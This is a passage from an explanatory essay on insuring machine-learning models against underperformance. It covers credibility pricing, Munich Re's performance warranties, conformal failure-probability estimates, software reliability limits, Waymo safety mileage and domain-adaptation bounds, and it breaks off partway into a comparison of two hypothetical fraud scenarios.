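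A price can be checked against synthetic data, because whoever creates the data knows the true risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses a synthetic data set to price cover for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Each simulated episode has a true failure probability that no pricing method can observe directly. A flat price for each product was wrong by $17,700 on average, while a price based on traces, the records of what the agent did, was wrong by $569. Traces were very good for ranking risks, but they didn't give an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. This matters for a warranty because an insurer could rank its customers correctly and still charge all of them too little. The result also comes from simulated episodes whose designers decided how behavior relates to failure.

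Actuaries use credibility theory to combine a short record with a longer one from similar risks. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars that enter new cities. The method gives more weight to experience from similar operational design domains, which are the sets of conditions in which a car is meant to drive. The study tests the method by predicting each city's record from those of the other cities.

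The basic version, the Bühlmann–Straub model, can be applied to the fraud vendor. It estimates the yearly chance of a shift as

Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate, with Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of years in the model's own record, and k is the variance due to chance in a single year divided by the variance of the true rates across models. Suppose similar models have an average rate of 20% a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models. Then k is 15. If the vendor's model has run for two years without a shift, Z is 2/17, or about 12%, and the estimate falls only from 20% to 17.6%. For three-month shifts, that reduces the expected yearly cost from $24,000 to about $21,200.

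The estimate depends heavily on the group of models used, and the vendor needs records of many deployed models to know the average rate of shifts and how much it varies between models. Ten combined years without a shift, such as one year for each of ten models, would be informative. The chance of such a record is 35% if the true rate is 10% a year, but only 3% if it is 30%. These figures assume that the ten models are independent. The record would be weaker evidence if all ten screened orders for similar shops targeted by the same criminals.

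### Tail risk and the decision threshold

In *Algorithmic Insurance*, first released in 2021 and later revised, Dimitris Bertsimas and Agni Orfanoudaki connect the price of cover to how a model makes decisions. They study models that sort cases into two classes, using breast cancer detection as their example. The model scores each mammogram, and a decision threshold determines which scores lead to further examination. This threshold is a setting inside the model, unlike the 12% threshold in the fraud contract. Lowering it means fewer missed cancers but more false alarms.

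An invented example shows why the most accurate setting may be expensive to insure. Suppose that among 1,000 mammograms, a high threshold leads to 5 missed cancers and 20 false alarms, while a low threshold leads to 1 missed cancer and 60 false alarms. The high threshold is more accurate, with 25 errors instead of 61. Suppose also that each missed cancer has a 1% chance of leading to a $1 million claim, and each false alarm costs $300. The table compares the two settings.

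| Threshold | Errors | Expected loss | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | $56,000 | $1,006,000 |
| Low | 61 | $28,000 | $218,000 |

The low threshold produces more than twice as many errors but has about a fifth of the tail risk. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm, although the losses from them differ enormously.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove that choosing the threshold that maximizes accuracy can lead to much larger worst losses than choosing the one that minimizes CVaR. The added tail risk grows with the square of the distance from the best threshold, so small errors add little and doubling the distance roughly quadruples it. In their mammography case, the threshold that minimized CVaR reduced tail risk by a factor of up to 13 compared with the one that maximized accuracy.

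They propose that the insurance contract should require the safer threshold. In the same case study, firms with well-calibrated models, whose scores match the actual frequency of disease, gained 14–16% under this arrangement. Firms with poorly calibrated models gained up to 65%, because the contract transferred risk, required them to recalibrate, and reduced the capital that regulators would make them hold. A fraud vendor could likewise reduce its payouts by blocking more doubtful orders. But the example contract doesn't cover false alarms, so the shop would lose those sales without compensation. The approach reduces total losses only if the calculation includes the costs of both missed cases and false alarms.

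The 2022 revision also allows for uncertainty about the size of the losses. It uses robust optimization, which looks for a decision that works acceptably across a range of possible values, including the worst. But the main analysis assumes that the data remain stable within each contract, so it covers chance, the threshold and the size of losses, all of which affect the price, but leaves out the third layer of the fraud contract. If a shift changed what a given score meant, the threshold that used to minimize CVaR might no longer do so.

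### How often to renew the contract

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki treat changing performance separately, by asking how long a contract should run before renewal if the model deteriorates at a steady rate. Let C be the cost of each renewal, and let s be the amount by which the yearly loss rate rises for each year since the last one. After t years, losses are accumulating at s × t dollars a year. Over a contract of T years they add up to sT²/2, the area of a triangle with base T and height sT. Adding the renewal cost and dividing by T gives the average yearly cost:

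C/T + sT/2.

A longer contract spreads the renewal cost over more years but allows the losses to grow. The average is lowest when its derivative, −C/T² + s/2, equals zero, which gives

T* = √(2C/s).

If a renewal costs $20,000 and the annual loss rate rises by $10,000 each year, T* is √4, or two years. The average cost is then $20,000 a year, half from renewals and half from deterioration. Renewing either every year or every four years would cost an average of $25,000 a year.

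Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume the formula's inputs, which are straight-line decay, its speed s and the renewal cost C, instead of estimating them from deployed models. A mistake in s can lead to a worse renewal schedule, but the extra cost is limited. If s is really $40,000, a vendor that renews every two years pays $50,000 a year, while renewing every year, the best interval, would cost $40,000. The mistake affects the price more, because the vendor would have budgeted only $20,000 a year.

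Payouts under a contract like the fraud vendor's also don't grow steadily when accuracy falls steadily. Suppose the miss rate rises by two percentage points a year. Apart from chance variation, the vendor pays nothing for the first year, while the miss rate climbs from 10% to 12%. After that, the yearly payout rate rises by $120,000 each year. If d is the time before payouts begin, repeating the derivation gives T* = √(d² + 2C/s). With d equal to one year and C still $20,000, the best interval is about 14 months, compared with about seven from the original formula with the same s and no delay.

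The original formula also works fairly well for sudden shifts. A model with a 20% miss rate costs the vendor $480,000 a year. Suppose the chance of a shift is 10% a year, and only a renewal, with retraining on new data, ends the added loss. The expected loss rate then rises by about $48,000 for each year since the last renewal, because a shift is increasingly likely to have happened. With s equal to $48,000, the vendor should renew about every 11 months. If the yearly chance is 30%, s is $144,000 and the interval is about six months.

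On this schedule a shift lasts about half the renewal interval on average, so the vendor has some control over how long shifts last. It can shorten them further if it notices them before the renewal date, but that depends on how soon it learns which orders were fraudulent. The calculation assumes that retraining works. If the new method of fraud remains hard to recognize even with new data, the vendor will renew on time and still pay $40,000 a month.

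## The view that model error can be priced from test data

Munich Re issued its first AI policy, for an anti-fraud model, in 2018, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company had no claims history to price from and was slow to build one. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that the product had few buyers at first and that Munich Re formed a dedicated team only in 2021. The people who built the business argue that they could start without claims because a model's developer has already measured how often the model fails.

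Developers routinely train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest. Michael Berger, Munich Re's head of AI insurance, told a Canadian insurance conference that if this testing is statistically robust, an insurer can "infer error distributions for specific models" and price the risk before any claim arrives (Urosevic, *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*). An error distribution gives the chance of each possible error rate, such as a 2% chance that a fraud-detection model misses more than 120 cases in a month.

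The argument is strongest where outcomes are plentiful. The operator of the steam generators described earlier had only eight cracked tubes to work with, and one of its forecasts ranged from 28 to 4,343. The fraud vendor, by contrast, saw 200 misses in a single test. Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter on Munich Re's AI team, told Deighan and Diesinger for *Insuring Non-Determinism* (2025) that credit card fraud is easy to price in this respect because thousands of cases occur every day. With 100,000 labelled fraud cases, the standard error of a 10% miss rate falls to about 0.1 percentage points.

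An insurer selling performance cover also doesn't have to predict whom a court will blame, because the policy pays whether or not anyone was negligent. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024), Berger explains that it pays either for each error or when an error rate crosses a threshold, whatever the cause.

### Predictions as an insured portfolio

Munich Re's main business is reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Suppose a home insurer collects $10 million in premiums and expects $6 million in claims, a loss ratio of 60%. A reinsurer agrees to pay any claims above $7.5 million. If storms push the total to $9 million, the reinsurer pays $1.5 million. The reinsurer agrees to this without inspecting each house, based on the insurer's past loss ratios, how much they varied, and how carefully the insurer chooses its customers and sets their premiums.

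Jascha Prosiegel, who led Munich Re's underwriting of AI risks in North America, applied the same reasoning to models in *Insuring AI*, the 2023 seminar slides quoted in the previous section. There, a model's predictions correspond to the home insurer's policies, and its expected error rate corresponds to the expected loss ratio. The insurer covers errors above the expected rate. In the fraud contract, 100 misses a month are expected, and an insurer that took over the vendor's promise would pay for those above 120.

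The comparison explains why Munich Re is willing to insure models that nobody can fully interpret. A reinsurer can price a portfolio of houses without knowing why any particular house will burn. Berger told Computer Weekly, in *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*, that his team's pricing approach works for any black-box model.

But house fires mostly have separate causes, while all of a model's predictions come from the same model. Munich Re's *aiSure*, the web page for its AI cover, describes AI as systematic, meaning that a model repeats the same mistake until someone corrects it. Berger says, in Urosevic's account, that standard actuarial assumptions such as the law of large numbers don't hold for AI output errors. Munich Re therefore hired researchers in mathematics and statistics and worked with Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley on new methods. The analogy is sound only if the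 insurer estimates how much the whole error rate can move from one period to the next, as a reinsurer does with loss ratios. An insurer that treated each prediction as independent would greatly underestimate the risk of the cover.

### From questionnaire to premium

A vendor that wants cover first answers questions about what the model does, what type of model it is and how the vendor measures performance. Munich Re's data scientists then talk to the vendor's. Bärnreuther says the team still examines each case individually.

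The first part of the assessment covers the development pipeline, the steps from raw data to a working model. Prosiegel's slides list the business problem, data preparation, training, and the arrangements for monitoring and updating. The insurer looks for reasons the test result could mislead, such as training data that don't represent the customers the model will serve. In Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*, Berger adds that the labelling process has to remain stable throughout the model's life. If the shop began to count unpaid returns as fraud, the measured miss rate could rise even though neither the model nor the thieves' behaviour had changed. The parties also agree on which uses the guarantee covers.

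The second part is a review of performance data, including how results vary over time and between subsets. The fraud vendor's single test can't show variation over time, but suppose the model has run for 24 months at a similar shop, missing an average of 100 out of 1,000 cases a month. Chance alone would produce a monthly standard deviation of about 9.5 misses. If the actual standard deviation is 15, conditions must also have been changing. Using 15 in the formula from the previous section raises the vendor's expected payout from about $30 a month to about $320.

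Unlike a single test set, a performance history therefore contains some information about distribution shift, but it is a poor guide to shifts larger than any in the record. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 gives practically no chance of a month with 200 misses, although the hijacked-account fraud described earlier could produce one.

Test results for subsets of the data help an insurer estimate how a change in the mix of inputs would affect the error rate. The model misses 5% of domestic fraud cases and 30% of foreign ones, and 20% of the shop's fraud cases are foreign. If that share rises to 28%, the overall miss rate reaches 12%, because 0.72 × 5% + 0.28 × 30% = 12%. An insurer can then ask whether the shop plans to sell more abroad. Prosiegel's list includes the business outlook for the model and stress tests, which measure performance under deliberately difficult conditions.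 A stress test for the fraud model might use a sample of mostly foreign orders, or imitations of fraud methods that have appeared elsewhere.

According to Emerj, Munich Re uses the assessment and the test procedure to estimate a probability distribution for the chosen metric and bases the guarantee's threshold on it. If misses averaged 100 a month with a standard deviation of 15, the model would exceed 120 misses (12%) in about 9% of months and 135 (13.5%) in about 1%. Raising the threshold from 12% to 13.5% would cut the expected payout from about $320 a month to about $25.

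To discourage exaggerated claims, Berger makes the payout depend on the size of the shortfall. Under the fraud contract, each extra miss above the threshold is worth $500 to the shop. If the contract instead paid a flat $50,000 for any month with more than 120 misses, the 121st miss would be worth $50,000, and the parties would have good reason to fight over how to classify a single order.

The last step is to set the premium. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes estimating the probability and severity of underperformance, with the model's robustness determining the price, but it gives no formula. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, gives a schematic one. The formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure by factors for the system, the sector and the risk of accumulation (many losses from one cause), then divides the result by one minus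 the profit margin. With every factor set to 1 and a 20% margin, the fraud vendor's expected payout of about $3,800 a year gives a premium of about $4,800. An accumulation factor of 3 would raise the premium to about $14,300. The proposal says that performance evaluations provide rough probability estimates and that insurers also need other inputs for pricing, including incident data.

### The conformal method and its assumptions

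Munich Re's researchers have also published a method for turning test errors into a failure probability. Singh, Sarna and colleagues, including Berger and Agni Orfanoudaki, describe it in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023). The method applies to models that predict a number, such as a battery's remaining health. It estimates how often the true value will fall outside a promised range around the prediction, without assuming that errors follow a normal curve or any other particular shape.

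Proponents start from conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to build ranges with a stated chance of containing the true value. Suppose a model has valued 999 houses that later sold. An insurer sorts the errors by size, ignoring whether each valuation was too high or too low, and finds that the 950th smallest is $19,800. If the next house is exchangeable with those 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that its error is no larger than the 950th, which would put the sale price within $19,800 of the valuation.

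An insurer has the opposite problem. The vendor has already promised a range, say $20,000 either side, and the insurer needs the probability. Singh and colleagues look for the widest conformal range that fits inside the promised one. If the 951st error is above $20,000, the widest range is $19,800 either side, which has at most a 5% chance of missing the sale price. The promised range is slightly wider, so it can't miss more often. When k of n past errors exceed the promised tolerance, the calculation comes to

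estimated failure probability = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

Here that is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 5%. The paper's simplified formula leaves out the 1 in the numerator, which makes little difference when n is large.

In this simple case, the method is hardly more than counting, but it comes with a proof that the estimate is conservative, meaning that on average it is no lower than the true failure probability. The average is over all the sets of houses that the insurer might have drawn. An insurer assessing one vendor usually has only one set, which could happen to contain unusually easy houses and make the estimate too low. Some variants use the data more efficiently but guarantee only that the true probability is at most twice the average estimate.

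Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true failure rate accurately. They used four kinds of model and up to 1,000 cases, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The estimates were cautious on average in every setting and varied less with more data.

The method can also allow for covariate shift by weighting past cases. Each case's weight is

w(x) = frequency of input x in the new data / frequency of input x in the old data.

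In the fraud example, the number of foreign fraud cases doubles and the number of domestic cases falls by a quarter, so their weights are 2 and 0.75. Weighting the 60 foreign and 40 domestic misses gives 2 × 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 150, which is the number of misses the model makes after the shift.

In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gradually strengthened the covariate shift. Under a strong shift, the unweighted versions underestimated the risk of failure. The weighted versions remained conservative on average, though individual estimates varied widely. But the researchers supplied the correct weights. A real insurer would have to estimate them from a sample of the new inputs, and before the sale it can only guess what those inputs will be.

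Weighting also requires that every kind of input in the new data could have appeared in the old, and that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. If the old data contain no orders from a given country, weighting cannot show how the model will perform there. It also cannot correct for a concept shift such as the hijacked-account fraud. Singh and colleagues leave arbitrary shifts to future work, and note that such shifts matter in finance and economics, where customers' behavior can change abruptly.

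The fraud model is a classifier, so a second paper is closer to its case. In *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024) estimate the chance that a model chooses the wrong class. Applying the regression method directly made the estimates too cautious to be accurate, so they loosened it. They report that the new version is still conservative in experiments, but it is unclear whether anyone can prove that it always will be. They tested it on five image datasets, randomly splitting each into a calibration set and a test set. A random split makes the two sets exchangeable, so the experiments show how the method performs without distribution shift.

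### The products on sale

Munich Re's aiSure includes cover for vendors that guarantee their models, for companies that lose money when their own models underperform, and for legal liabilities such as discrimination claims. The first kind is closest to the fraud contract, and its terms vary widely. One start-up predicts the health of electric-car batteries from data, without physical tests. According to Bärnreuther, if its prediction is wrong by more than 2%, the customer receives eight times the start-up's fee for assessing that battery.

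Another client guaranteed that its software would find every fault in a set of solar panels and raise no false alarms. A 100% guarantee means that every error leads to a payout, not that the insurer expected perfection. Bärnreuther says the price depends on the level the vendor chooses. If the fraud vendor paid for every miss instead of only those above 120, its expected payout would be $50,000 a month.

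In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began offering cover built on aiSure. Mosaic underwrites and sells the policies, and Munich Re supplies the technical method. In Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, Munich Re says the partnership brings its long experience of underwriting AI through aiSure to reinsurance. The initial limit is up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, 2026; Insurance Edge, *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover*, 2026). Since a Canadian dollar is worth much less than a euro, the highest possible payment depends on the currency. In any of the three, the limit is well above the $5.28 million that the vendor in the example contract would owe if the fraud model missed every case for a year.

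The Mosaic policy pays when a model misses an accuracy target set in the policy. Munich Re calls the structure "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays according to a measurement, such as wind speed, so the insurer doesn't need a long investigation of the loss. Mosaic requires past data on the model's predictions and the actual outcomes, and uses them to judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic.

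Armilla sells a performance warranty that likewise pays when a model misses a threshold in the contract. The insurer Chaucer and the reinsurer Greenlight Re back it. Armilla's current description states no payout limit, whereas the 2024 term sheet capped the payout at the model's annual cost. The company also sells AI liability insurance under a separate policy underwritten at Lloyd's, the London insurance market (Armilla, 2025).

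### What is known about claims

None of these companies has published a loss ratio, a count of claims or the total premiums collected for its performance cover. Outsiders therefore can't see Munich Re's eight years of results, which would be the best available test of Berger's argument. Mosaic's Dennis Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the product has claims experience but gave no figures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* relied on insurers' public materials for its survey. The insurer Allianz reports in *AI Risk* that losses from AI in general still lag behind the growing risk, so even a complete record might contain few claims.

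Munich Re has described a few claims without giving amounts. Berger told Risk & Insurance that one involved a fraud-detection model that happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data contained. Neither the data nor the developers' work had changed for the worse, so this was the kind of chance variation that an insurer can price from test data. In another, the relation between inputs and correct answers changed, and the client's monitoring and retraining were too slow. The client took a couple of months to restore performance and lost money meanwhile because the model was making decisions automatically.

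Bärnreuther gives a fuller account of what may be the same loss. A fraud model had learned that short-term hotel bookings were a strong sign of fraud. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many honest customers began to make such bookings. This concept shift led the model to produce more false positives and false negatives, and its developers couldn't retrain it fast enough. Munich Re had several small losses.

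These cases show that Munich Re has paid for losses caused by distribution shift as well as by chance, but not that it charged enough. The company still sells the cover and now supports other insurers that sell it, which suggests that its losses have been tolerable. But a reinsurer of its size could also afford to subsidize a small line of business while it learns.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict more broadly that concerns about whether AI liability is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning AI, and they expect policies that cover them expressly to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They recommend analyzing AI risks in separate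 categories, so that difficulty in insuring one kind of loss doesn't lead people to doubt that others can be insured.

That last recommendation helps the case for accuracy warranties, which concern a narrow and measurable kind of loss. The rest of the argument applies less well to them because it is about liability, while Mosaic markets its policy as covering a risk that traditional cyber and technology policies don't address. The growth of cyber insurance also shows only that insurers could sell it. They had claims to learn from as the market grew, whereas Berger argues that an insurer can set a sound price before it has any claims.

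*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the think tank CSIS, is less optimistic. It cites a 2025 study by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for insurability and was under strain on five more. In CSIS's view, the most fundamental failure is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or how the customers control them. Munich Re addresses much of this objection for performance cover by requiring vendors to open their models and test data to inspection before they get a policy.

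### Test data and next year's data

Inspection can't overcome the main objection, that a test set provides evidence only about data like itself. Even a very large one can't include a method of theft that nobody has used yet. Bärnreuther accepts this. He says that test data provide "a really good estimation for the price today", and that the greater uncertainty is how the world will change. He gives the example of a company that lost more than $300 million when its model kept overvaluing houses after prices dropped.

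Insurers reply that they don't rely on the test result alone. Munich Re's policies generally last one year, so it can set a new price once it has seen how the model performed. Before selling a policy, it examines how the vendor monitors the model and how quickly the vendor could release a retrained version. It also caps its total exposure to fraud models, since a new form of attack could affect several of them at once. It may pause or adjust the guarantee for applications built on another company's model.

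Most of these precautions limit how much a shift can cost. In the fraud contract, a shift that doubles the miss rate costs $40,000 a month, so a team that recovers in two months instead of six saves the insurer $160,000. A one-year term limits how long the insurer is tied to an outdated price, but the insurer must still pay for a shift that begins in the first month.

The insurer still has to estimate how likely such a shift is, which it can't do from the vendor's test result. Munich Re may be able to do so from its records of the models it has insured since 2018. It would then price large shifts from past claims, as insurers usually do, and use test data for the smaller, more regular errors.

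## The view that past performance cannot bound future failure

An insurer that uses past claims to price cover for large shifts has to assume that future shifts will resemble past ones. Sceptics doubt that any record of good performance, whether from a test or from years of use, justifies that assumption. They can draw on work from the early 1990s, when software engineers asked whether testing could ever show that a flight-control program was safe enough to carry passengers. They can also draw on learning theorists, who later worked out what can be inferred from a model's correct answers in one setting about its errors in another.

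### Software fails without wearing out

A router often fails because something in it has changed, such as a cracked joint, but a program doesn't age this way. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are present from the start and throughout its life. These are design faults, or mistakes in the program itself, and each is harmless until an input triggers it. The failures look random because the program's surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order.

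A failure rate therefore belongs to a program in a particular use. Suppose a checkout program crashes on any order of more than 99 items. At a shop where one order in 10,000 is that large, it fails 0.01% of the time. At a wholesaler where one order in 50 is that large, the same program fails 2% of the time, or 200 times as often. Engineers call the frequencies with which a system meets each kind of input its operational profile. The failure rate is a sum over the kinds of input:

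failure rate = sum of (frequency of each kind × chance of failure on that kind).

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that an operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Engineers can convert a router's time in a high-temperature test into years of normal use because heat speeds up some failures in a known way. Software has no such stress factor. A small change in an input can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and failures come from specific combinations of events that nobody thought to check.

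A machine learning model fits this description, except that it fails on far more inputs. Hong and colleagues count the training data as part of an AI system's operating environment, so an object missing from those data lies outside the conditions the system was built for. The fraud model's 10% miss rate likewise depends on both the model and one shop's mix of domestic and foreign fraud.

### What failure-free testing can show

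Critical systems on airliners often had to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the limit isn't excessive. But showing that a program meets it is difficult.

Suppose a system has run n trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would make the record even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

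n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A fraud model that caught all 300 test cases would have an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate. To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, a program would have to run for three billion hours without failing, which is about 342,000 years on one computer. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would still take about 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure.

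Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. For an observer to be confident after a 1,000-hour test that the system will run for a million hours without failing, they must have believed this almost from the start.

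Both calculations can be too optimistic, because failures may cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure makes the next more likely. A system that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row if its failures are independent. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, their formula gives about a 73% chance of passing all 300. The system fails as often in the long run, but its failures come in bursts that a short test will probably miss. A fraud model could behave like this if thieves repeat a trick that works.

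Engineers can repair faults as they find them and use a model to project the improvement forward, but the improvement slows as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini applied a model of this kind to test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

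A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. Engineers gain confidence in a fix only by running the program for a long time afterwards. This is a problem for a vendor that relies on retraining to end a shift, because retraining can change a model's answers to every kind of input at once, so the old model's record is weaker evidence about the new one.

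Combining several programs reduces errors less than it first appears to, because the programs can fail on the same inputs. Suppose a shop uses three fraud models that each miss 10% of fraud cases, and follows the majority. If their misses are independent, the majority misses 2.8% of cases. If all three miss the same cases, it still misses 10%. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

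A vendor's past successes don't guarantee that its next model will work as promised either. If each of its models has the same unknown chance of performing as warranted, and all n so far have done so, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes out of ten. The formula also assumes that the new model is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

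Regulators responded in different ways. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limits for software errors, because nobody could verify with enough confidence that software met them. It relied on good development practice instead. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety systems.

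### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths.

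The fleets have grown much faster than that. Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that they add about 50 million miles a quarter, so they probably passed 275 million in July and reached about 350 million by the end of November.

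It is less clear whether those miles prove what Kalra and Paddock wanted to prove. The 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Waymo's own comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse than comparable human drivers would have had.

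*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that the calculation also assumes an unchanged vehicle in unchanged conditions. Waymo has changed both. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the company's cars and software change so often that old miles may have been driven by what is effectively a different product. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025. The national death rate also covers every kind of road, while robotaxis serve particular cities. A December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls it misleading to compare driving in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones.

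A car fleet can have good overall crash statistics and still have a specific fault. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway, and six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective measures, but regulators said the cars kept entering construction zones. There were no injuries or collisions, so the incidents hardly affect the crash statistics. They closely fit the 1993 description because several copies of one design made the same mistake on the same kind of input, and a repair didn't fix it.

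Kalra and Paddock's practical conclusion also still partly holds. They argued that test-driving could not demonstrate safety before the public began to use the cars, and Waymo collected much of its mileage by carrying passengers. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked out two cases in which evidence from before the road tests changes the required mileage, to 69 million miles in one and 476 million in the other. Simulation is another possible shortcut, and Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their own paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing makes very long tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulated conditions and the method of judging the results can be trusted.

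Common failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If Waymo's roughly 64 crashes were independent, its true rate should lie between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, well below the human rate. The same mileage would provide little information about deaths, because human drivers would be expected to cause only about half a death over that distance.

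### Error on data without answers

A model that fails often is easy to measure only where someone knows the correct answers. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues considered a model tested on old data, for which the answers are known, and then used on new data, for which only the inputs are. They proved that

error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ.

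D measures how far the inputs have shifted. Any two models of the same family, such as two decision trees of a given size, disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. D is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of models in the family. A vendor can estimate D from the inputs alone, without knowing the correct answers. λ (lambda) is the smallest sum of the error on old data and the error on new data that any single model in the family can achieve, so it is small if one model could do well on both. Calculating λ requires correct answers for the new data.

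The proof takes three steps. Let h be the vendor's model and h* the model that achieves the total λ.

1. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The error of h is therefore at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. Their rate of disagreement on the new data is at most their rate on the old data plus D.
3. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their errors there.

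Adding these together leaves the old error of h, D, and the errors of h* on both sets of data, which make up λ.

A general bound on errors is too loose for this contract even when it is valid. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 orders a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The model blocks 900 fraudulent orders and 400 honest ones, and misses 100 frauds, so it makes 500 errors, or 0.5% of all orders. If D is 0.3% and λ is 0.6%, the bound is 1.4%, or 1,400 errors a month. A model that approved every order would make only 1,000. Even if D and λ were both zero, the bound would still allow 500 errors, all of which could be missed frauds, while the warranty's threshold is 120.

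In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál showed that no method can do without the bound's unknown term in general. They studied methods that learn from old data with answers and new data without them. Such methods can fail if no single model does well on both sets, even when the inputs are similar, or if the inputs differ too much, even when such a model exists. Assuming covariate shift doesn't solve either problem. That assumption helps little with an order unlike any in the old data, because the vendor never learned the right answer for that kind of order.

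They also examined weighting, the correction that Munich Re's researchers use for covariate shift. Weighting can greatly improve the result on one problem and badly harm it on another, even when the two problems look the same to someone who lacks the correct answers for the new data.

### Two worlds with the same orders

The fraud shop is a simple case of the same problem. In World A, nothing has changed since the test. In World B, thieves now place small repeat orders through hijacked accounts, and some of the odd-looking orders that used to be thefts now come from honest travelers. The shop receives the same 100,000 orders in both worlds, and the model gives each order the same score in World B as in World A.

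The two worlds differ only in which orders are thefts. In World B, 70 approved orders that were honest in World A are thefts, and 70 blocked orders that were thefts in World A are honest.

| | World A | World B |
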